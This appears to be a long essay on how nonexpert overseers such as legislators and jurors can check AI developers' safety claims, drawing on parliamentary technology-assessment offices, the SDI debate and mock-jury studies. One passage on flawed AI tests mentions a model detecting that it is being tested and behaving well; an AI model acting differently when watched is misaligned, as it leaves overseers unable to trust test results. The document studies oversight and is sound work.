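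Outsiders can check some claims about AI. An expert who says that a model's safeguards are weak can show this by getting past them in front of the committee. A developer can't prove as directly that its safeguards are strong, but it can let people with a record of breaking into systems try to get past them, and a legislator can understand the result. Outsiders have much more trouble checking whether future AI systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend. Nguyen describes intermediate cases, which he calls cognitive swamps, where checks exist but are, for a time, too obscure for outsiders to use. He suggests that high finance was like this before the mortgage crash. AI risk may be similar. If so, indirect evidence should improve as forecasts succeed or fail, though perhaps too late to prevent the first serious harm.

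Nguyen also argues that experts can be useful on cognitive islands. Someone with partial knowledge can recognise a person who knows more, for example because they keep changing their mind after thinking over that person's arguments. This helps a legislator who has worked on AI for some years more than it helps a juror who first hears of it at trial.

Levy's objection applies to every field. He accepts that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria are good but thinks they help only people who already trust roughly the right sources. People who reject climate science often say the consensus is groupthink. To answer them, a layperson would have to know whether climate scientists rely on each other too much. All scientists rely on their colleagues' work, and Levy argues that only someone who knows a field well can say how much reliance is too much. Anderson's search began with Wikipedia, which people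 who distrust climate scientists may also distrust.

Independence is often easier to judge for a single AI risk claim. A legislator can find out whether a reviewer ran any tests, who paid him, and where his data came from without understanding how the whole field works. She would still miss subtler kinds of dependence. For example, if most reviewers learned their methods at the same few companies, they may all overlook the same problems.

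People may also fail to use evidence that is readily available. Anderson herself found that only about half of Americans believed in 2010 that most scientists thought global warming was occurring. She describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate change. Among people who favoured individualism and social hierarchy, 23% accepted an author as a trustworthy expert when the author called the risk high, and 86% did when the author called it low. Among people with egalitarian and communal values, the figures were 89% for high risk and 51% for low, so both groups were judging the experts by their conclusions. A committee could reduce this temptation by rating its witnesses' expertise and interests before it learns what they will say.

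## The case for technical staff who work for nonexperts, and the record of parliamentary offices

On the third view, an overseer doesn't have to understand AI herself, as long as some of the people who do work for her and not for the developer. A legislator who can't judge a developer's answer could hire staff to read a system card in full, notice a missing test and draft the follow-up question, and she would still make the decision.

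The best-known attempt to give nonexperts their own technical staff is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* (van Est, Nentwich and colleagues, 2016) explains that the OTA was meant to correct an imbalance, because the executive branch had plenty of scientists and Congress had few. Several European parliaments set up similar offices from the 1980s onwards.

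Bulgaria's parliament had no technology assessment office to help it in 2012, when it gave a temporary committee a few months to study shale gas. The committee held three hearings with outside experts. Van Est and colleagues report that the members mainly listened, though some complained and others seemed offended by the experts' opinions. Critics doubted the committee's impartiality. The researchers thought it lacked someone to analyse and combine what the experts had said, a view that people who work in technology assessment would be inclined to hold.

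### Why staff might manage what members can't

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialism, such as running an experiment. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about the work competently with the people who do it. After decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, Collins tested himself by answering the same technical questions as one of them. Nine physicists read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

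A legislature's AI specialist might need only interactional expertise. She could know that testers should try a model with its safeguards off, and ask whether they did, without being able to run the test herself. But although Collins learned to talk like a physicist, his test didn't show that he could tell when a physicist was wrong. Interactional expertise also takes years of conversation with specialists, so staff can't acquire it shortly before a hearing.

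Another advantage of staff is that a legislator works with them repeatedly. Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence about experts, but that she would seldom have them. A legislator may meet a developer's witness only once, but if she works with an adviser for five years, she can find out how often his warnings proved correct.

The adviser also has to work for people who disagree with each other. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that this led OTA to protect itself by cultivating neutrality. A president can choose experts who share his aims, but an office that serves Congress answers to both parties and many committees, and the people it offends this year may control its budget next year. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, quotes Bimber's remark that OTA's design emphasised "both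 the appearance and reality of non-partisan, neutral competence".

OTA did not have that reputation at first. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that a Republican congresswoman resigned from OTA's board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Critics on the left called the office a rubber stamp for the White House. OTA slowly won acceptance under John Gibbons, who became director in 1979.

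### How an office produces an assessment

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has 13 permanent staff and can produce about 30 major briefings a year. Bennett (2026), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, describes the process from the inside, as head of the office. It goes roughly like this:

1. Members, their staff, committees or POST's own team suggest a topic. POST checks that no other research team in Parliament is already covering it and discusses the proposal with a board of MPs, peers and outside scientists.
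2. POST announces the project and invites contributions, usually for six to eight weeks.
3. A PhD student on a 13-week placement usually does much of the research and drafting, with a permanent member of staff as supervisor. They spend the first three weeks reading and settling the scope.
4. Between weeks two and five, the student interviews up to 15 people, who may include academics, companies, campaigners and civil servants.
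5. By week eight there is a first draft. The limit is 3,600 words plus a summary.
6. Two colleagues check the draft for impartiality and clarity. Outside reviewers then have ten working days to comment. They include academics, the relevant government department and every contributor whom the briefing names.
7. In week 13 the head of POST and a professional editor go through it. POST then publishes it and sends it to whoever asked for it, who can follow up with questions in confidence.

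If POST interviewed an AI company and named it in a briefing, the company would see the draft. It could then point out mistakes, but also press for softer wording.

OTA worked on a larger scale. According to Warner, a full assessment in the early 1980s took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost $500,000 on average. A small team wrote it, while universities and companies did much of the research under contract. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from different sides of the issue met about three times to criticise the work, and up to 100 outsiders might review the draft. The director then sent the report to OTA's board with a memo listing the reviewers' main criticisms and OTA's responses. The board had six Democrats and six Republicans, half of them from each chamber.

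The Bundestag hires an outside research institute to operate Germany's office, TAB, for five years at a time, according to Grunwald, who runs it. TAB belongs to neither the parliament nor the government. About every 18 months, committees and parties send in 40 to 50 requests, and TAB has the resources for around 12. The research committee must choose which requests TAB takes on, and must do so by consensus, so a governing majority can't block every topic that would embarrass it.

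After OTA closed, technology assessment in the United States moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The four offices compare as follows.

| | Independence | Speed | Confidential enquiries | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Board split evenly between the parties | One to two years for a full report | Staff briefed members and their aides | Board could issue subpoenas; some staff had security clearances |
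| POST | Impartial parliamentary staff, with a cross-party board | Three to six months | Yes, mainly about recent briefings | Depends on people who agree to help |
| TAB | Outside institute on a five-year contract | Topics chosen about every 18 months; some shorter reports | Works mainly through one committee | Commissions reports from specialists |
| GAO | Separate agency that works for Congress | Often a year or more; short summaries are quicker | Advises members and committees on request | Legal right to federal agencies' records, but no general right to companies' records |

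The last column matters most for catching omissions, because staff can't notice a missing test result if the developer has the only copy. GAO mentions its "broad investigative and audit authorities" in its entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by the network of European offices. Those authorities would help if a federal agency held a developer's test results, but much less if the results had never left the company.

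### Missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme whose ultimate goal was to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called "Star Wars", would study lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. Congress had to decide how much to spend on it, and many of the people who knew most about the technology worked in government departments or weapons laboratories with a stake in the decision.

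OTA hired Ashton Carter, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked for the office before and later became Secretary of Defense. Warner reports that Carter and his manager at OTA, Peter Sharfman, had security clearances that let them attend briefings on the designs of specific nuclear weapons. No member's personal aide had a clearance that high, and only a handful of committee staff did. In October 1983 Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, where he heard about progress on Excalibur, an X-ray laser that would draw its power from a nuclear explosion.

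The following April, Carter (1984) concluded in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely for the public to expect or the government to base policy on. He left open whether a more modest defence would be worth having.

Members of Congress would have had trouble working out Carter's reasons on their own. Weapons that met the requirements did not yet exist even in a laboratory, and if someone did build them, the Soviet Union could adapt. A missile is an easier target while its engines are burning, and those of the American MX missile burned for three minutes, until it was 200 kilometres up. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of about the same size, carrying 25% less, could finish burning in under a minute, at a height of only 80 to 90 kilometres, where the atmosphere would stop some kinds of beam from reaching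 it. Carter also pointed out that the administration had never made clear whether it wanted a perfect or a partial defence, so there was no standard for measuring progress.

Carter's access to secrets may have helped him defend these conclusions more than it helped him reach them. He had seen the classified studies, but he wrote that he could give a fully adequate picture without them, because the physics was well known and the designs were still too vague for classified details to matter. The study he cites on fast-burning missiles was also unclassified. Critics without clearances were making similar arguments, and the astronomer Carl Sagan told people that they could read either Carter's paper or one by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. But a supporter of SDI could always tell the campaigners that secret work had solved the problem, which was harder to tell Carter because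 he had seen the classified studies.

In June 1984 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The department complained of "numerous errors" and false conclusions, and experts from the SDI office and the Los Alamos laboratory had written detailed criticisms. Congress again faced experts who disagreed about physics that its members couldn't follow.

Gibbons asked three people to review the paper and the Defense Department's criticisms: Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Undersecretary of Defense. All three praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it.

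Warner objects that none of the three reviewers was really independent, because they were all unsympathetic to missile defence, though he gives evidence of this only for Townes. He misses the better objection that Kent was partly reviewing work he had contributed to, since Carter's acknowledgements thank him for helping with the research. Gibbons also picked the reviewers himself, and a withdrawal would have embarrassed his office.

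Some of Warner's complaints about procedure are reasonable too. The paper cost $29,700, $300 less than the director could spend without asking the board, and the board never formally reviewed it. Politicians and journalists took it for OTA's official view anyway. Carter and Sharfman showed a draft to an Army official, who told them it contained sensitive material from other offices, but they never obtained a formal security clearance for it. Even so, Warner accepts that Congress needs analysis that doesn't come from industry, lobbyists or the executive branch.

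The Office of Technology Assessment followed with a full report in 1985. The report's advisory panel included Carter and people from Bell Labs and Sandia, a weapons laboratory. The office did not try to resolve the debate over missile defence. *SDI* (1988) went into more technical detail, including on software. The system would have needed software that could track and attack thousands of warheads within minutes. Engineers could simulate this, but they could not fully test the system short of a nuclear war.

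The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported OTA's conclusion that the system would likely suffer a "catastrophic failure" the first time it faced a Soviet attack. It also reported OTA's view that probably nobody could produce the necessary software in the foreseeable future. OTA's own wording seems to have been more careful. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which disputes the finding, gives it as a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, which could be less than one half. A member of Congress who read only the newspaper would probably have thought OTA's claim was stronger than it was.

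The United States never built the system, so nobody knows whether the software would have failed. OTA only had to show that the evidence gave Congress no good reason to rely on the software. An overseer likewise has to decide whether the evidence gives good reason to rely on a developer's safeguards.

### What studies of influence have measured

We can't tell from one success how often such offices catch a bad answer or wrongly object to a good one. The most detailed study of a parliament with such an office is *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017). Kenny, Rose and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 157 people, including MPs, peers and staff, and followed two committees and two bills. Some of the researchers worked or had worked at POST, and one aim of the study was to inform POST's work.

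Of the 85 people who answered a question about whether research was useful to them, 83 said that it was. They used the word loosely, for anything from academic papers to charities' briefings. The answers about judging research were less reassuring:

| | Confident in appraising research | Named POST as a regular source |
|---|---|---|
| MPs | 6 of 11 | 5 of 23 |
| MPs' staff | 15 of 22 | 4 of 32 |
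| Parliamentary staff | 37 of 45 | 7 of 52 |

Parliamentary staff were more confident than MPs, as supporters of technical staff would hope, but the numbers are small and nobody tested whether confidence matched ability. Kenny and colleagues found that the briefings staff wrote for the two committees did not explicitly appraise the evidence. One MP said that members could be "bowled over" by a witness's figures without knowing where they came from. At least one staff member checked the methods behind an academic report because its conclusions differed from everyone else's, but the researchers don't report whether this turned up a mistake.

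POST's own figures measure how much its work is used. Bennett counts 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited it between January and July 2025. He thinks, probably rightly, that this understates POST's influence, because members don't always say where they got something and private meetings leave no citations. But the count doesn't distinguish a member who used a briefing to expose a minister's mistake from one who copied a statistic out of it.

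The entries in the EPTA survey have the same limitation. POST's entry cites a 2009 survey of 50 parliamentarians, more than 80% of whom had used its briefings more than once in the past year. TAB's entry says that direct influence is hard to show, and cites satisfied members and demand for more studies than TAB can carry out.

Grunwald gives a few examples of direct influence, though he says that most studies affect members' thinking more indirectly. After a TAB study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to promote research into the health risks of nanomaterials. Another study found that a long power cut across much of Germany would start killing people within days, and it led to a review of the country's emergency planning. These examples suggest that TAB can draw attention to a danger, but they don't show that it can tell when a company is giving a misleading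 account of one. Nobody has measured what share of misleading accounts any of these offices detects.

### Slow, vulnerable, cautious and hard to check

AI developers may move too fast for offices like these. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, so an OTA-style assessment of the first would probably have come out after the second. POST takes three to six months, which is faster but would still miss most hearings. Both POST and TAB have introduced shorter formats, but a short report won't help much if the staff have to learn the subject first. A specialist who followed the main developers all year could answer a committee's question the same afternoon. POST mostly can't do this because, as Bennett explains, it has too few people to maintain the range of knowledge required.

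A legislature can also abolish its advisory office. In March 1984 Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on OTA's board, worried that taking on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office. Republicans closed it in 1995, after winning both houses of Congress. They were also cutting many other things, so the missile reports may have had little to do with the closure.

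TAB has lasted since 1990, and the Bundestag renewed its mandate unanimously in 2023. Grunwald credits the consensus rule, among other things, with protecting it from being closed as OTA was. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because OTA was closed even though its board was evenly split between the parties. Grunwald still calls parliamentary technology assessment fragile. After each German election, 60% to 80% of committee members are new, and most of them have never heard of TAB.

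Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could bring the office back by funding it. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million for this, but the final budget didn't include the money.

Bimber's explanation of why OTA was neutral also suggests why such an office might avoid saying that an answer is bad. POST's briefings contain no conclusions or recommendations of its own, and TAB offers the Bundestag options and leaves the choice to politicians. This makes sense for questions that depend on people's values, such as whether to ban a technology, but less sense for whether forty refusals in testing show that a model can't break into a hospital. An office could say that they don't without saying what the law should be. Carter did roughly this when he rejected a near-perfect defence but left open the case for a partial one. His paper also set off a fight that a more cautious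 one would have avoided, which gives an office worried about its survival a reason for caution.

Finally, members have to trust the staff, whose work they can't check either. One MP told Kenny and colleagues that a specialist adviser had shaped an inquiry's research to support the adviser's own view and had tried to influence the committee's conclusions. Warner suspected much the same of OTA. He counted about four critics of SDI for every supporter on the advisory panel for OTA's full report.

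Some of Warner's remedies would help whichever side was right. He wanted OTA to print the criticised agency's comments at the back of a report, as GAO already did, and to let members of its advisory panels publish dissents. A legislator reading an assessment of an AI developer could then see each of the company's objections next to the staff's reply. Even if she couldn't tell who was right, she could see whether either side had ignored a point, which is the test Anderson recommends to laypeople. OTA's director did some of this privately in the memo to the board.

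### What the offices have done on AI

These offices have worked on AI, but mostly on its effects. Three members cited POST's research in a July 2025 debate about generative AI in schools. POST also helps run a scheme that places academics in Parliament three days a week, and one of those academics covers AI. TAB has studied what ChatGPT means for education. Neither Bennett nor Grunwald describes a project that tested a developer's claims about the dangers of its models.

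In an April 2025 assessment of generative AI, GAO listed unsafe systems among the risks, but wrote that definitive statements were difficult to make, partly because private developers don't disclose some key technical information. Carter had government clearances and spent three days at Livermore, whereas GAO's staff had no equivalent right to inspect a private company.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests developers' models, but it is part of the government. MPs who want to know what its testers found have to rely on the executive branch for technical expertise, much as Congress did before 1972.

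## Whether jurors can tell sound technical testimony from flawed testimony

Legislators would need technical staff less if they could recognise weak evidence when a witness described it. Brewer's argument implies that they can recognise only the few errors that general logic exposes. Psychologists have tested whether jurors can recognise weak evidence by writing several versions of an expert's testimony that differ only in whether they contain a particular flaw.

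### One experiment in four versions

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave 223 jury-eligible adults from southern California a 16-page summary of a made-up trial of a man accused of sexually abusing his ten-year-old stepdaughter. A psychologist testified for the defense that suggestive questions can distort a child's memory, and described an experiment he had done with 200 children. In the experiment, a medical student gave each child a check-up, and then a research assistant posing as a nurse asked the child what had happened. The psychologist said the police had asked the stepdaughter similar suggestive questions.

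In the sound version of the experiment, the assistant asked half the children neutral questions and the other half misleading ones, and she did not know what result the psychologist expected. Each of the other versions had one flaw:

- **No control group.** The assistant asked every child misleading questions. If the children made mistakes, nobody could tell whether the questions were to blame, because children may misremember a check-up anyway.
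- **A confound**, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The neutral questions were all about central details, such as what the medical student did, and the misleading ones were all about minor details, such as what the room looked like. Children might do worse on the second set simply because they had paid less attention to the room.
- **Experimenter bias.** The assistant knew what result the psychologist expected, so she might have steered the children towards it without meaning to.

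Each participant read one version and rated the quality of the psychologist's evidence from 1 to 7. The researchers also checked whether participants had noticed the relevant detail, for example that every child got misleading questions.

| Version | Noticed the detail | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | – | 4.85 |
| No control group | 93% | 3.77 |
| Confound | 86% | 4.28 |
| Experimenter bias | 90% | 4.32 |

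The sound version received a significantly higher rating than the version with no control group, but no other difference was statistically significant. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez had found the same pattern in 2009, using the same three flaws in a sexual harassment case.

Most participants who read a flawed version could say what the psychologist had done, but many apparently didn't realise why it mattered. A clearer summary would probably not have helped them much. The mock jurors in the PCB trial also remembered most of what they heard.

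A missing control group may be the easiest of these flaws to see because people often ask "compared with what?" in everyday life, but Hans cites a survey in which only 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. A juror can spot the confound only if she notices that the groups differ in two ways and realises that either difference could have produced the result. Spotting experimenter bias requires knowing that an interviewer's expectations can influence the answers.

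McAuliff and Duckworth overstate their result when they call jurors insensitive to confounds and experimenter bias. Participants rated the versions with these flaws about half a point below the sound one, a difference of roughly 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 for the version with no control group. If these figures are taken as rough estimates of d′, a juror whose threshold was halfway between the two average ratings would flag 67% of studies with no control group and 33% of sound ones. For confounded studies, the figures would be 59% and 41%. Only about 55 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Jurors may be slightly sensitive to confounds and experimenter bias, but not enough for an overseer to rely on.

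The participants made little use of indirect evidence either. Half of them read that a prestigious journal had published the experiment after other psychologists reviewed it favourably, and the other half read that nobody had reviewed it yet. The two groups' ratings of the experiment's quality did not differ significantly.

### Judges and lawyers miss the same flaws

The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera and her colleagues ran similar experiments on judges and lawyers. In one, judges read about a sexual harassment case and decided whether to let a psychologist testify about her research. They would have admitted the testimony 17% of the time when the research was sound, 11% when it had no control group, 17% when it had a confound and 24% when it allowed experimenter bias. The differences were not statistically significant.

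In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reports that 95% of lawyers who read the same materials would have asked the judge to exclude the testimony. They questioned the sound study's design as often as the flawed studies' designs. This looks like general scepticism, though a lawyer's job is to oppose the other side's expert whatever she thinks of the research. A later experiment also asked lawyers how scientifically reliable the research was, a question they could answer without considering a client's interests. A missing control group did not affect their ratings, but they rated the research higher if other scientists accepted it.

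Surveys suggest that judges don't always realise what they don't know. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed state judges for *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001), and Dillon cites their survey. Most of the judges had no clear understanding of falsifiability or error rates, but few asked the interviewers to explain the terms, according to McAuliff and Duckworth. They also cite a survey in which nearly 80% of judges said expert testimony was rarely too technical for them.

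Some bad answers are easier to catch. Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, quotes a judge who asked a forensic witness for the error rate of his method. The witness said it was zero, and when the judge asked how that could be, he explained that every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. A person without statistical training can see that a conviction doesn't prove the method right.

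Jurors don't seem to be much worse at spotting flawed technical testimony than judges and lawyers, who have more education and far more experience with evidence. Law school may not help, since studies that followed law students found no improvement in their reasoning about statistics and research methods. A council that relies on its lawyers to assess a developer's tests may therefore do little better than one that relies on its members.

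Training in research probably helps people judge technical evidence, but perhaps not by much. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) compared people with doctorates with members of the public. Everyone read short criminal cases, each with a summary of a study suggesting that a witness's memory might be wrong. Both groups trusted studies of about 1,000 people more than studies of about ten. In one experiment, the larger sample raised average confidence from 43 to 70 out of 100 among people with doctorates and from 53 to 68 among members of the public. People with doctorates also put five to seven points more trust in studies that repeated earlier work or combined the results of many studies. Members of the public did not, even though they had read a glossary of the terms and passed a test on it. The experiments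 did not include a planted confound, so they don't show whether people with doctorates would have spotted one.

Training on a particular subject may help too. CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, found that judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than laypeople or lawyers did. Most of the judges had received training on forensic evidence since joining the bench. They had probably also seen more such evidence in court than the other groups, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

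### Why juries' verdicts look better

Studies of real trials are more reassuring. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided cases that juries were hearing. The judge agreed with the jury in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the study with more than 300 criminal trials in four places and found a similar rate. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury had usually acquitted someone the judge would have convicted.

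Disagreement was also about as common in complex trials as in simple ones. Hans takes this as evidence that juries' misunderstandings are not the main cause of disagreement, because juries should misunderstand more in complex trials.

This only follows if judges understand the complex evidence better than juries do. If both find it equally confusing, they need not disagree more as the evidence gets more complex. The experiments suggest that judges and jurors often miss the same flaws. Suppose that in 20 trials, an expert's study has a confound that leads to the wrong verdict. If neither judge nor jury can see the confound, they will agree on the wrong verdict in all 20. Outside reviewers who all rely on an AI developer's own results can agree for the same reason.

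In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) used how often judges and juries agree to estimate how often juries are right. Judge and jury agreed in 80% of Kalven and Zeisel's criminal cases and 77% of the newer ones, excluding hung juries. But both convict most defendants, so they would have agreed 62% of the time if each had convicted at its usual rate regardless of the evidence.

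Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p, and that one's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 77% gives an accuracy, p, of about 87%. The formula also gives 13%, since two people who are each wrong 87% of the time will agree just as often. If judge and jury often make the same mistakes, they will agree more than the formula predicts, so the true accuracy is lower. Spencer therefore treats 87% as an upper estimate for juries in these cases, provided that judges are at least as accurate as juries on average. Most of the cases were ordinary felony trials, so accuracy may be quite different when a verdict depends on a scientific study.

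In *Civil Juries and Complex Cases*, Lempert (1993) rated how defensible the verdicts were in 13 long or technically difficult trials that scholars or journalists had examined closely. According to Hans, he rated 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible and gave the other two low ratings. The sample is small, and Lempert chose the trials and rated the verdicts himself, but these cases are closer to a dispute about AI than a burglary trial is.

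However, a jury can reach a defensible verdict without detecting any flaw in the evidence. In one of the trials, a trade secrets case, the chemistry appeared to mystify the jurors. Lempert still thought that all but one favoured a sensible outcome, because they could decide the case fairly without understanding the chemistry as a scientist would. A jury can also believe a flawed study and be right, if other evidence supports the same verdict.

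Jurors did less well in a trial about asbestos. Several plaintiffs had a lung disease called asbestosis, and their expert testified that it gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that it progresses differently in different people. The jury awarded damages on the assumption that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. Hans fairly blames the lawyers rather than the jury. But the jury still didn't notice that the expert had left out something material, and a council hearing from a developer may have no opposing lawyer to point out such an omission.

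The experiments are compatible with the studies of real trials because they measure whether people notice a flaw, while the trial studies measure whether the verdict is reasonable given all the evidence. A person can notice a flaw without changing her verdict. In McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, removing the control group lowered ratings of the psychologist's evidence by about a point but had no significant effect on verdicts. Wiechert and colleagues found that even people with doctorates, who trusted the larger studies much more, did not change their views of the defendant's guilt in response to those studies.

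The experiments are therefore more relevant to whether overseers can detect inadequate answers, while the trial studies are more relevant to whether they will make reasonable decisions anyway. A city council deciding whether to buy an AI system can weigh many things besides one developer's test results. But if its decision depends on those results, the other evidence won't protect it from a flaw in them that it can't detect. The experiments also left out things that might have helped participants notice flaws, such as an opposing expert, direct questions and group deliberation.

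### The prosecutor's fallacy

People also misinterpret sound statistics. Suppose a forensic expert testifies that 1% of the population would match the DNA found at a crime scene, and that the defendant matches it. Many people conclude that there is a 99% chance that he is guilty. This mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, treats the 1% chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that someone who matches is innocent, which is what the jury wants to know.

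That depends on how many other people might have left the DNA. Suppose one person left it, and before the test, the defendant and everyone else who could have left it were equally likely to have done so.

| Other people who could have left the DNA | Expected matches among them | Chance that the defendant left it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

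The popular answer of 99% is right only if there is one other suspect. Even then, 99% is the chance that the defendant left the DNA, and he may have had an innocent reason for being there.

Defence lawyers can encourage the opposite mistake by arguing that the match is worthless because 100 other people in the town would match too. But the match multiplies by 100 the odds that the defendant left the DNA, and that could be decisive when combined with other evidence.

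A council could make both mistakes with an AI safety test. Suppose the model that refused to break into a copy of a hospital network did so in all 300 of the testers' attempts. Its safeguards count as weak if they fail on 1% of attempts. Weak safeguards would have about a 5% chance of no failures in 300 independent attempts (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The witness tells the council, "If our safeguards were weak, there would be only a 5% chance of a result this good, so we are 95% sure that they are strong."

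The witness has committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose that of 100 safeguards like these, 95 are weak and five are so strong that they would almost never fail. About five of the weak ones will get a perfect score by luck, and so will all five strong ones, so about half of the safeguards with a perfect score are weak. If only 50 of the 100 were weak, the witness's figure would be about right. The council therefore needs to know how safeguards like these have performed in the past, which the test doesn't measure.

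A council member who dismissed the test because weak safeguards sometimes pass would make the defence lawyer's mistake. The perfect score still raised the chance that the safeguards are strong from 5% to about 50%.

A low failure rate can also mislead people who forget how many attempts there will be. If safeguards fail on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Hans reports that people also find a probability of 0.001 more impressive than "1 in 1,000", perhaps because they give too little attention to the 1,000. She and her colleagues recommend that experts show such numbers in tables. Legislators could ask developers for a table showing the number of attempts, the number of failures and how many attempts they expect once the model is in use.

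### The same flaws in AI tests

Some flaws in a developer's tests resemble a missing control group. Suppose a developer says that its model would be little help to a terrorist, because volunteers using it completed only 30% of the steps in a practice biology task. The claim depends on how many steps people complete without the model. If they complete 5%, the model helped a great deal, and if they complete 30%, it may not have helped at all. Many council members could probably think to ask about this, but the mock jurors had an advantage, because the psychologist told them that every child got misleading questions, whereas a developer that ran no comparison may not say so.

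Confounds are harder to see. Suppose a developer reports that testers got past its old safeguards twelve times and its new ones twice. A specialist firm tested the old safeguards for six weeks, while the company's own staff tested the new ones for two weeks. The number may have fallen because the new safeguards are better or because the testing was weaker. The system card could disclose both testing arrangements, perhaps fifty pages apart, and a council member could read the whole card without realising that the comparison is unfair.

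An even less visible confound arises when a model detects that it is being tested. If it behaves well, the developer may not know whether it did so because the tasks differed from those in ordinary use or because it detected the test. Reading the system card more carefully won't solve this, because the card may not contain the information.

People who judge a model's answers may be biased if they know which result their employer wants. Anthropic's survey of 16 of its own staff had a similar weakness. An overseer can often find out who judged the answers, but she has to know that this matters.

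Developers can have another AI model grade the answers instead of their own staff, and may then report how often this grader agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) shows that a high agreement rate does not meaningfully limit how biased a grader can be. For example, suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers are harmful and the grader labels every answer harmless. It agrees with a perfectly accurate human reviewer 95% of the time but misses every harmful answer. A legislator would learn more by asking how many of the harmful answers the grader caught.

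## Whether opposing experts and direct questions improve detection

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to check experts' methods but accepted that some bad science would still reach juries. It expected opposing lawyers to expose most of it by cross-examining the expert and calling experts of their own. A committee that invites a critic to testify alongside a developer relies on much the same idea.

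Challenging testimony might help nonexperts tell sound testimony from flawed testimony, or it might just make them doubt everyone. Researchers have to challenge both kinds to find out which.

### Attacks on good and bad testimony

Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested the effect of an opposing expert in a 2008 experiment that Hans describes. Members of the public read about a trial in which the defence called an expert whose research was either good or poor. Those who also read testimony from an opposing expert were more sceptical of the defence expert, even when the research was good. Participants could tell good research from poor to some extent, but the opposing expert did not improve this ability (d′). It made no difference whether the opposing expert criticised the research methods directly.

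Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, had already found the same pattern in three studies, which used a sexual harassment case, research on child witnesses and a murder trial.

Kovera's explanation, in her article for the Association for Psychological Science, is that jurors who hear an opposing expert start to doubt that other scientists accept the research, and then doubt both experts. Disagreement among experts is a reason for caution, but one dissenting witness is weak evidence that a field is divided, because a party with enough money can usually find somebody to disagree. A developer could exploit the same reaction in overseers by hiring an expert to dispute an accurate critic.

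Kovera reports one exception. In a 2015 experiment, an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw in a study and how it undermined the conclusion, and those jurors became better at judging the research.

Cross-examination has a mixed record too. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) tested it on students who acted as jurors in a sexual harassment case. An expert described a study with poor construct validity, meaning that it did not really measure what the expert said it measured. Cross-examination did not make the students more sensitive to this flaw. In a later experiment, well-informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise a missing control group.

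The most discouraging result comes from a 2019 experiment by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera with 192 mock jurors. A psychologist testified about a person's score on an intelligence test. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, in some versions she admitted under cross-examination that her expectations could have made the results invalid, because school officials had thought every child she tested might need remedial classes. The admission did not help jurors judge the test. Chorn and Kovera could not think of anything else a lawyer could have added to the questions.

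A missing control group was also the only flaw that clearly lowered ratings in McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, so a lawyer may only have to remind jurors of something they already partly know. Teaching someone a new idea during a hostile exchange is much harder. If a legislator gets a developer to admit that its own staff graded a test, her colleagues may still give the admission no weight.

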